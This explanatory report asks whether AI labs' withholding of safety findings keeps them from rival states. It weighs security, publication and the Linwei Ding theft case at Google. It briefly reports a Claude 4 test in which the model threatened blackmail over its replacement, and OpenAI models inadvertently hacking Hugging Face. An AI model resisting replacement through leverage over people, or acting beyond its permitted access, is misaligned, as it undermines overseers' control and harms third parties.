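# Does secrecy at AI labs keep safety findings from rival states?

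## What AI labs withhold, and what withholding is supposed to achieve

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can fail or help people do serious harm, and how to prevent both. Much of this work happens at AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The labs publish some of their results in papers, blog posts and system cards (documents released with a new model that describe how the lab tested it) and withhold the rest. When lawmakers or outside researchers ask for more openness, AI companies and some officials reply that rival states, above all China, would read the results too.

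That reply assumes that an unpublished result stays out of the rival's reach. But spies may steal it, an employee may take it to a new employer, or the rival's own researchers may work it out within months. Whether a lab's secrecy keeps a result from a determined state is a factual question, and the answer can differ from one result to the next.

### Kinds of safety finding

A safety finding is a result of a lab's safety research. Findings take several forms, and a rival could do different things with each.

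Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a training method in which human raters compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices, and the original model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the core technique in 2017. Labs have since used it to make models both more useful and less willing to assist with harm, so it is hard to classify as only a safety method. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the policy research organization RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) imagine a rival that obtained the technique before its publication. Even without a finished model to run, the rival could have used the technique to improve every language model it trained from then on.

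An evaluation tests how a model behaves or what it can do. OpenAI and Anthropic once evaluated each other's models and published the results. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning model o3 better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable in simulated abuse. A published evaluation can include a method, which another developer can run on its own models, and a score, which matters more to someone looking for the model that is easiest to misuse.

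Interpretability tools let researchers examine the computation inside a model as well as its answers. One such tool, the sparse autoencoder, is an additional network that learns to break a model's internal activity into a very large number of features, many of which respond to a recognizable idea. In 2024 Anthropic published features it had found this way in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and others connected with deception and unsafe code. Turning a feature up or down changes what the model does, so researchers can also use the tool to steer a model.

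Discovered failures are cases in which a model does something its developer did not want. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a state AI bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes one from Anthropic's system card for Claude 4. Testers let the model learn that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge of the change was having an affair, and the model indicated an intent to blackmail the engineer. Some failures happen outside tests. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a report the next month, OpenAI conceded that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

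The last kind of finding is a measured dangerous capability. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first have access to its strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such a finding can be just a statement that a model has crossed a threshold, or it can be a complete attack that the model worked out during the test, which is much more useful to a rival.

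In 2026, Anthropic published details of some such attacks and withheld details of others. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks that its researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other works against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) issued a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found more serious weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, and they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Although they withheld these details from the public, they reported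 the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

### A law that requires publication

In California, labs no longer decide entirely for themselves what to withhold. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, with some provisions to follow, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

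These large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part.

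The bill is meant to give governments evidence on which to base later policy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while public bodies check the companies' claims, and reports that New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The expert group whose advice shaped the bill had drawn a comparison with the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and hid it. Companies with the best information about a danger also have their own reasons to keep quiet about it, which may have nothing to do with foreign rivals.

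BSA, a trade association for software companies, objected to a draft of the bill, arguing that publishing detailed risk assessments and mitigations could give "bad actors" a roadmap. That concern applies to criminals as much as to hostile states. Companies also worried about commercial competitors. In November 2025, they were still unsure how to comply while protecting their trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025).

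Legislators had by then narrowed the bill in response to its opponents. The draft that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in July 2025 would have required large developers to describe their safety protocols "in specific detail" and publish their assessments of risks from models they use only internally. The final law requires them to send summaries of those internal assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months by default, and exempts the summaries from the state's public records act.

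The July draft already contained the other safeguard, a right to redact, and it survived into the law. Under section 22757.12(f), which AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, a developer may make redactions that are necessary to protect any of the following:

- its trade secrets
- its own cybersecurity
- public safety
- the national security of the United States

The developer may also redact information to comply with federal or state law. In the published version, it must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as the concern behind the redaction permits. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

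A company that believes a passage would help a rival state can already lawfully remove it. Redactions must be "necessary", but the company is the first to judge that, and the subdivision doesn't require anyone else's approval beforehand. *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a June proposal for a federal law, includes similar grounds for redaction, but an independent evaluator would read the unredacted documents and publish a view on matters including whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic also proposes that public readers should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to someone with full access.

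SB 53 requires companies to describe their approach and summarize their assessments. These provisions don't require a lab to explain publicly how its new training method or interpretability tool works, so labs can still choose whether to publish most of the findings described above.

### The secrecy argument as a chain

Labs have several possible motives for that choice, including commercial advantage and embarrassment. To justify it by reference to a rival state, four things have to be true:

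1. The finding would help the rival in a way that harms others.
2. The rival would not soon have it anyway.
3. The lab's confidentiality keeps the finding from the rival.
4. The head start, meaning the time during which the lab has the finding and the rival does not, lasts long enough to matter.

The argument needs all four conditions to hold, so it can fail even if each one is likely. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, all four would hold only about 41 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). These numbers are illustrative, and the conditions are not actually independent. If any condition fails, the rival either gets the finding or has no harmful use for it, while researchers elsewhere who could have built on it go without.

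How much harm results from a rival learning a finding depends heavily on the finding. If a rival's lab adopts a method that makes its models refuse to help with biological weapons, people everywhere are probably safer, whereas a working attack on encryption would probably make them less safe. The rival also has to be able to use what it learns. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is worth little without the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. A large state may have all of these, or be able to get them.

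Whether the rival would soon have the finding anyway depends partly on how hard it is to discover. The RAND study calls the period during which know-how gives its holder an advantage its "shelf life", and puts it at anywhere from weeks to years. The December cryptography statement fits poorly with the case for secrecy, because two companies found such weaknesses separately and, by their account, in recent months. The companies note that American labs are not the only research labs, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But two American labs working with comparable models and methods are more likely to make the same discovery than an American lab and a Chinese one, so the example doesn't show how quickly a rival state would catch up.

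Confidentiality can be tested more directly, because some attempts to take secrets from AI companies are publicly known, including cases at Google and OpenAI.

How long a head start must last depends on how the time is used. It ends when a rival works out the finding or obtains it from the lab. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to standards without the cryptographic weaknesses in the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Keeping the weaknesses secret until the middle of 2027 would therefore give both companies time to finish, but slower organizations would remain exposed. A training method has no comparable date. If it helps a rival by improving each new generation of models, a six-month delay may matter a great deal in a close race and hardly at all otherwise.

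The main subject here is the last three conditions: independent access, confidentiality and the length of the head start. Evidence about espionage, rival research and lab security is relevant to many findings at once, while harm has to be judged largely case by case.

### Withholding, security and model weights

Withholding means not publishing, whereas security means preventing theft and leaks, for instance by limiting who can open a file, vetting staff or watching for unusual copying. The December statement contains examples of both. Anthropic and OpenAI withhold their methods, and they also work on security by restricting internal access to the findings and tightening the protection of their most capable models.

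Whether to publish a finding and how well to secure it are separate decisions. A lab that decides against writing a paper has withheld its finding completely, yet any employee with a company login may still be able to read about it. Another lab may have excellent security and publish the finding anyway because it thinks everyone should use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same distinction, setting out what it would take to protect a piece of know-how from a given attacker while taking no position on which know-how a lab should share. Withholding a finding can keep it from a rival state only to the extent that the lab's security can keep that state out.

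Much of the concern about security at AI labs has centered on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without repeating the research and training that produced it. SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework that covers ten topics, including how they secure the weights of unreleased models. None of the ten topics is how they secure research findings.

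Model weights are large files that a lab can confine to guarded servers, and a thief has to get the files off those servers. A finding may fit into a few sentences and exists in code, documents, messages and people's memories, so an overheard phone call can reveal it.

RAND has one scale of security levels for weights and another for "algorithmic insights", its term for techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. RLHF fits that definition well. Test results, such as a model's attempt at blackmail or its score on a hacking evaluation, fit less well because they don't improve a system by themselves. But staff record these results in the same documents as the techniques and discuss them in the same meetings, so both can leak by the same routes.

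## Three views on whether secrecy works

People who agree that AI research leaks easily still disagree about what a lab should do with a finding. Some want labs to keep more to themselves and improve their security enough to stop the leaks. Others think that a state like China will get the research whatever the labs do, so labs may as well publish it for everyone else's benefit. Still others would publish most findings and keep a few secret.

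Most people in this debate were writing about model weights, techniques for building more capable systems, or AI research in general, and few were writing specifically about safety findings. An argument that holds for one of these may not hold for another.

### Withholding, with tighter security

The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a dispute that followed a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical program manager at OpenAI, sent its board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said he was fired for leaking other information and called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI said the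 memo had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

He set out the argument at length that June in an essay series called *Situational Awareness*. In the essay *Lock Down the Labs*, he considers it a real possibility that American companies will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work of human experts, within three or four years. He wants them to protect both their model weights and what he calls algorithmic secrets, and he thinks protecting the secrets is more urgent. In his view, stealing the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would not have helped China much. But he argues that researchers were already working out the techniques AGI would depend on, and that a rival who learned them could use them in every later training run.

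He estimates what the secrets are worth from the rate at which algorithms improve, which he puts at about half an order of magnitude a year. This means that each year a lab needs roughly a third as much computing power as the year before to reach the same result. At that rate, a two-year lead in techniques is worth as much as a computing cluster 10 times larger, and a four-year lead as much as one 100 times larger, which is the range he gives. By comparison, he thinks US export controls on advanced chips raise the cost of computing for Chinese labs perhaps threefold.

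Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a similar rate, with the computing power needed for a given level of performance halving about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the computing power needed falls by a factor of about 1.7 over a head start of only six months. These figures also cover all algorithmic progress, and any one finding accounts for only part of it.

Some individual techniques may still be very valuable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 that many algorithmic secrets "are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He wanted the US government to help protect them, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*.

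Aschenbrenner and Amodei were talking about techniques that make AI more capable. Their argument applies to a safety finding only if the finding also makes AI more capable or helps a rival in some other way. RAND's commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives several examples. A developer can use RLHF to train a model toward freedom and equality or toward Chinese Communist Party ideology. An evaluation of how well a model can hack can also be used to train models to hack. Researchers work on interpretability mainly to check that systems are safe, but in a few cases their discoveries have inspired more efficient model designs. Those designs don't make models safer, and they are especially useful to developers short of advanced chips, such as Chinese labs.

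Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a rival that learned RLHF early. Its advantage would have compounded from one generation of models to the next. RLHF would have made those models better aligned and easier to use, so a safety technique would have strengthened the rival's products. The example illustrates how much a leak could matter, but not how long the developers could have kept the method secret.

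Secrecy can also leave a rival unsure which approach will work. Aschenbrenner gives an example from 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons. His results suggested that graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a chain reaction can continue. After repeated appeals from his colleague Leo Szilard, Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe, working in Heidelberg, made a similar measurement, got it wrong and ruled graphite out. The German nuclear project had no published figure to check his result against, and it chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner thinks this choice ultimately doomed the project.

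If he is right, withholding one measurement set Germany back by far more than the time it takes to repeat an experiment. But this happened only because Bothe made a mistake. If Bothe had measured correctly, Fermi's silence would have delayed Germany by a few months.

Supporters of secrecy don't claim that the labs are secure. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already downloading all American AI research every night. Aschenbrenner adds that a spy could learn a great deal by going to parties in San Francisco or looking through office windows. He sees this as a reason to fix the security, and writes that probably only dozens of people at a lab need to know how to implement a given breakthrough, so the lab could vet and closely monitor them. He points to quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though an employee could give away the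 firm's advantage in an hour's conversation. In 2024 he also believed that China was not yet spying as hard as it could, so labs only had to stay ahead of more ordinary espionage while they prepared for worse.

One objection to strict security is that it slows research. Aschenbrenner replies that the United States would do better to advance at 90 percent of its current speed and keep the results than to advance at full speed and lose everything to theft. His argument compares perfect security with none, but real measures would stop only some thefts, and the delays would affect safety researchers too. Aschenbrenner also doubts that companies can withstand an all-out theft effort on their own. He cites a security expert's estimate that even after a private crash security program, China could probably still steal the weights of an AGI system if that were its top priority. He concludes that protection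 against such an effort requires the government.

The delay matters to him partly because the leader could use it to make its systems safer. A lab could spend an extra six months on alignment research at the critical point if its lead were one or two years, but not if it were one or two months.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general version of this argument years earlier, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). He considers a case in which making an advanced system controllable takes six months of work that can begin only when the rest of the system is finished. A developer that is a year ahead can stop and do the work. If its competitors are close behind, stopping may mean losing the lead to one that is less careful. Safety measures that make a system slower or less capable raise the same problem, because only a developer with a comfortable lead can adopt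 them and stay ahead. Sharing algorithms and source code narrows the gap between competitors, so Bostrom thinks it could increase the danger in the last stages of development.

This reason for secrecy depends on how the leading lab uses the time it gains. If the lab uses that time to release products faster, secrecy helps it commercially without making anyone safer.

### Publishing

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, agrees that security is poor but reaches the opposite conclusion. In a July 2024 letter, he argued that closing off AI models "will not work and will only disadvantage the U.S. and its allies", as Time reported. He wrote that China is good at espionage and that most technology companies are far from able to stop it from stealing model weights. He expected that if all models were closed, a few big companies and America's geopolitical adversaries would have the leading ones,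 while startups and universities would miss out.

Meta was giving its own models away at the time, so it had a stake in the argument, and its policy has changed more than once since. In 2025 it indicated it would be more "careful" about open release (Jiang, *Meta changes course on open-source AI*). In August 2026 it announced plans to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market (Fortune, 2026). Zuckerberg's letter was about weights, but its reasoning also applies to findings, which are smaller and can leak in more ways. This reasoning assumes that the state is looking for the finding and would recognize its value.

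Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used to favor secrecy because he thought openness would lead to an intense race won by someone who cut corners on safety. He explains why he changed his mind in the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can either way, and that the Chinese government will find out what American labs are doing even if the American public doesn't. The Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project, the US program that built the atomic bomb, even though the program was hidden from Congress.

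Both sides can cite the history of the atomic bomb. Keeping Fermi's measurement out of the journals was enough as long as Germany had no other way to learn it. But leaving results unpublished did not protect them from the Soviet Union, which had informants inside the project.

Kokotajlo is more worried about what secrecy does at home. If a company trains AGI in secret, a few dozen people will have to judge whether the system is trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and officials will decide which of their concerns to take seriously. He thinks the most likely result is that these people will wrongly believe the system is safe. He wants labs to publish their safety cases, documents explaining why a developer believes its system won't cause a catastrophe, and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. He roughly estimates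 that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. He expects it to help China only a little, because most of what China could read would be either already known there or no use for going faster.

Bostrom argues that outsiders would help more with safety than with the rest of AI research, because developers get better feedback about what their systems can do than about whether they are safe. A lab finds out that it has overestimated a model's abilities when the model fails at a task, but it may not find out that it has overestimated the model's safety until something goes badly wrong. Groupthink and optimism about safety can therefore persist for longer, and outside researchers can help to correct them. He also notes that safety benefits everyone, which may make it more attractive to researchers who have no commercial interest in AI. Openness about safety techniques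 seems to him "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much about other things.

Countries without large AI labs would also lose from secrecy. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) warns against safety requirements that hold back development or perpetuate old inequities between countries. This would happen to a country whose developers had to meet such requirements without access to the leading labs' methods.

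Arthur Kantrowitz made a broader case for openness in his 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness*. According to *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, he argued that secrecy harms a country more than it helps in the long run, even when the country is competing with an adversary over technology, so more open societies would tend to do better. This claim is about whole societies over long periods, so even if it is true, a lab could still be right to withhold one dangerous result for six months.

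### Whether a rival's safer systems benefit everyone

Advocates of publication also argue that a rival's use of a safety finding can benefit the country that discovered it. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which the United States develops a better way to detect deceptive outputs from AI models. If it classifies the method, its adversaries continue with less safe systems, and the risk that one of them loses control of its AI stays the same. If it publishes the method, its adversaries' systems become safer and, according to the post, the United States keeps its lead in capabilities.

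The argument depends on harm crossing borders. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) gives the example of a person who uses AI models to engineer a dangerous pathogen. The danger is the same whether that person lives in China or the United States, and neither government benefits from a race in which a model from either country could cause a catastrophe.

The United States set a precedent during the Cold War when it shared permissive action links, which control the use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. But according to RAND's commentary, American officials worried about doing the same for Pakistan. They feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness, which would increase the overall risk.

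The commentary describes a similar danger with AI, because a government is more likely to use a system militarily if it trusts it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a safety method halves the chance that a military AI system fails, and the rival responds by deploying three times as many systems. The rival would then have one and a half times as many failures, so a method can make each system safer and still increase the total danger. A more controllable system is also more effective, which is a further danger if the government controlling it is hostile.

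The two sides also disagree about how separable safety and capabilities are. The LessWrong post accepts that RLHF improves both. It suggests removing the details that would help with capabilities and, where this is impossible, accepting a small disadvantage. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that publication "costs nothing strategically". The post also says interpretability tools and evaluations add little to capabilities, whereas RAND's commentary cites both as safety research that a rival could repurpose. Neither measures how large the effect is. A finding that contributes slightly to capabilities but prevents serious accidents would still be worth publishing.

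### Who gains more from publication, attackers or defenders

In February 2019 OpenAI said it would not immediately release the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2, because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. Other researchers defended publishing similar models, arguing that malicious actors could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat.

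Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, trace these arguments to computer security, where researchers who find a software flaw normally warn the company responsible and then publish it. This usually works well because the company can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet. Misuse of AI can be much harder to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and a software update can't stop people from relying on voices to recognize each other.

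Shevlane and Dafoe propose comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. For each side, this depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, and whether they can use it. Publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a result but could not discover it. For defenders to benefit, there must also be a solution that is easy enough to adopt widely. For instance, replacement standards exist for the cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI found to be weak, but organizations need time to switch to them.

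A state with excellent AI researchers can discover many findings by itself, so publishing those helps it little. But if only a handful of the world's best scientists could produce a result, publishing it helps even a very capable state. Ready-made code is most useful to less capable attackers, because a strong team can reconstruct it from a paper. Publishing an idea without the code may therefore hinder criminals, but it does little to hinder a state.

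Shevlane and Dafoe don't list theft among the main ways attackers obtain knowledge without publication, but it has the same effect. The more likely a state is to steal a finding, the less it gains if the finding is published. This supports publishing, but only as far as that state is concerned. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable adversaries, since many other people who might misuse a finding have far less talent and computing power. Zuckerberg's argument about China therefore doesn't show that publication is harmless.

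They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They argue that a researcher should instead ask which decision the whole field should make. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

That conclusion doesn't directly apply to safety findings. Shevlane and Dafoe leave out benefits of publication unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, and concentrate on deliberate misuse. In an appendix they discuss accidents, where the danger comes from a defect in the technology and researchers can reduce it by repairing the defect. Many safety findings concern such defects. If a lab reports that a common training method makes models deceptive, other labs can stop using the method, and the report gives attackers little help. But if it publishes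 a model's complete plan for attacking a power grid, attackers can use the plan immediately, while the grid's operators may need years to replace vulnerable equipment.

### Sorting the findings

Most of these writers would publish some things and protect others. The AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna was already asking in *Clopen AI* (2016) which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, take a similar approach to relations between governments, where they find that both the risks and the benefits of cooperation depend on the area of safety research. The proposals differ considerably in where they draw the line:

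| Proposal | What to share | What to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Safety techniques, information about risks, developers' goals | Algorithms and source code, especially in the final stages of development |
| AI Futures Project | What the newest systems can do, safety cases, monitored access for researchers | Model weights |
| *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* | Alignment code, training procedures, evaluations | Techniques that mainly increase capabilities |
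| RAND's commentary | Risk management methods, danger thresholds, lessons from incident reporting | Technical safety methods |

RAND's commentary is the most cautious of the four, partly because it covers a different decision, which is what the United States should discuss with China. China is the only recipient in those discussions. A published paper also reaches every other lab, university and government, so the benefits to weigh against the risk are much larger.

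The practical case for sorting is that strict protection is expensive and slows down everyone it covers. A lab with a short list of secrets can limit each one to the people who need it, much as Aschenbrenner proposes for the most important breakthroughs, and outsiders can use everything else. The list can also change over time. Bostrom points out that if advanced AI is still far off, research published now will probably have spread widely by the time the race becomes close, so early openness may do little harm. But he warns that a lab that reserves the right to close its research later can't credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

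Even a short list of secrets can be hard to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between how valuable a technique is and how easy it is to defend. One of their examples is the attention mechanism, the central part of the transformer design used in modern language models. It transformed the field, yet it is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call. They therefore doubt that labs can rely on protecting only their few most valuable secrets. Choosing which ideas to guard helps only if the lab can protect them, and it has to choose before an idea has spread around the company.

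The company deciding what to withhold also has its own interests. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes why a lab might hoard safety work. Being known as the only safe lab attracts corporate customers, and safer models are often more useful, so sharing the methods helps competitors. A lab with these motives can still cite national security. An outside evaluator with access to the withheld material could check whether that is the real reason, and Anthropic has proposed a similar check for redactions under a federal law.

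Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say which techniques belong on the list. They call the choice between spreading and controlling broadly useful techniques "highly contested".

### Four questions behind the disagreement

If Andreessen's assumption is right, withholding findings has so far kept them from everyone except China. Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Known thefts can show which methods work and how long thefts go unnoticed, though the most successful ones may never become public.

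According to RAND's commentary, China's researchers will probably discover most of the same technical secrets sooner or later, even without theft. The sooner they do, the less even perfect security can achieve, so the case for secrecy is much stronger if they usually need years.

The three views differ on how much security labs can achieve. Aschenbrenner thinks labs can resist ordinary espionage and, with the government's help, perhaps an all-out effort. Kokotajlo expects China to learn what is happening anyway. The proposal to guard only a few findings depends on labs being able to protect those few, including any that someone could explain in a short conversation.

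RAND's commentary argues that a lead of just a few months could be an important advantage, especially if AI progress speeds up. If secrecy delays a rival's access to a method that makes AI more capable, the rival is weaker during those months. But delaying access to a method that only prevents accidents leaves the rival's systems more dangerous than they need to be, and other labs and researchers have to do without the method too.

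## What thefts and breaches at AI labs have shown

The most detailed public account of a theft from an AI developer comes from the prosecution of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Ding copied documents about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI models. His trial showed how he got confidential documents out of the company and why Google took so long to notice, though the secrets at issue were not safety findings.

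### How Linwei Ding copied Google's files

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips working together. Google designs some of these chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and buys others from Nvidia. It has also written software that connects the chips and divides the work among them. Ding worked on this software, and his job gave him permission to read confidential documents about the whole system.

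According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential material to a personal cloud account on May 21, 2022, and continued at intervals until May 2, 2023. He copied text and screenshots from Google's internal documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded those, which required no hacking. The Wire China reported in its account of the trial that he uploaded 129 files on the first day and nearly 600 over the first three months.

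Ding was looking for work in China at the time. In May 2022 he had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing startup called Rongshu, which offered him a job as chief technology officer the following month. He accepted without telling Google. In August, Yuan asked him to tell Rongshu's software group about Google's intranet, and asked whether any confidentiality requirements applied. Ding put off the talk until his return to China and answered that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. Whether or not he was right about the law, it is hard for a lab to protect a safety finding when a researcher may be able to remember all of it.

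Ding spent five months in China from October 2022 and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. He left Rongshu in the spring of 2023, set up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and got it into MiraclePlus, a Chinese program that funds and trains startups. On November 24, 2023, while still employed by Google, he presented the company to investors in Beijing. On one slide, he claimed that fewer than 10 people in the world could build computing systems on that scale and that he was one of them. In a document he sent to a company chat group a few days later, he wrote that Zhisuan only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's system.

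### Nineteen months without detection

Google had security measures that should have made this difficult. According to the indictment, they included software that monitored transfers out of the network, a system that compared where employees swiped their badges with where they logged in, and automatic limits on network access for staff traveling in China. Prosecutors said Google also restricted the most sensitive documents to employees who needed them for their work. Ding's lawyers disputed this, saying that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

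The jury convicted him of theft anyway, which means it thought Google had taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets. The law requires only that much of a trade secret's owner, and such measures can still be far too weak to stop a state.

Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, explained at the trial that the monitoring software had missed the uploads because it looked for identifying information, such as a document's author or internal folder, which Ding's copying and pasting had removed. The amount of data also made the uploads harder to find. The software that tracks uploads and downloads records about six million events a day, and a broader monitoring system records about three trillion data points.

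Google did catch a later upload, of 66 files that Ding sent from China to a second personal account on December 2, 2023. An investigator called him on December 8. Ding said he had no other job and was not looking for one, and he signed a statement that he had deleted all the Google material in his possession. The investigator closed the case without discovering that more than 1,000 files were still in the first account. Later that month, Ding downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer.

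In the same week as the call, he had an intern scan his badge at a Google office in California so that he would appear to be working there. His laptop's network address showed that he was in China. Google did not flag the mismatch, although its badge system existed to catch this kind of discrepancy.

At the end of December someone outside the company told Google about the presentation in Beijing. Investigators searched Ding's past activity only after this tip and found the earlier uploads, about 19 months after the first and almost eight months after the last. Ding had just resigned and had a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7, 2024. FBI agents searched his house on January 6. The trial account attributes the discovery to the outside tip, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft.

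Because thefts can take a long time to detect, a lab can't be sure how long its head start will last. If it withholds a finding for six months, a theft could end the head start on the second day without the lab's knowledge. If detection takes as long as it did at Google, the lab will learn of the theft only after the six months are over.

### Counting what he took

Published figures for Ding's theft range from seven trade secrets to 14,000 pages, mostly because they count different parts of the same material. The indictment cites more than 1,000 files. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's fuller count of 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages. That count covers everything he uploaded between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023, including 4,374 screenshots.

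Prosecutors identified 105 of these documents, totaling 2,425 pages, as trade secrets. These are the "more than two thousand pages" mentioned in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. By the government's count, then, about 8 percent of the documents and 17 percent of the pages were trade secrets. The indictment sorts them into seven categories, covering the design of the TPU, the software that manages large groups of chips, and a custom network card, among other things.

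The number of documents that legally qualify as trade secrets is a poor measure of what a rival could learn. A document has to meet several conditions to qualify, and a competitor may still use one that doesn't to learn which approaches a company tried and abandoned.

### The verdict and the partial acquittal

A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025, prosecutors expanded the case to 14 counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories. On January 29, 2026, after an 11-day trial and less than three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted him on all 14.

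Anyone who steals a trade secret for commercial gain can be guilty of theft, but economic espionage also requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. To prove this, prosecutors relied on Ding's actions in the second half of 2023, when he cited Chinese national AI policy in a presentation for investors, applied to a government-sponsored "talent program" in Shanghai, and named a state-owned supercomputer maker and a government think tank among his prospective customers.

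Ding had finished the main uploads by the spring of 2023, but his contacts with state bodies dated from that autumn. At a hearing, Judge Vince Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer Ding's earlier intent from his later conduct. Prosecutors replied that Ding could have had the plan from May 2022, and that his download of the files in December 2023 was part of the same crime. The judge answered that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

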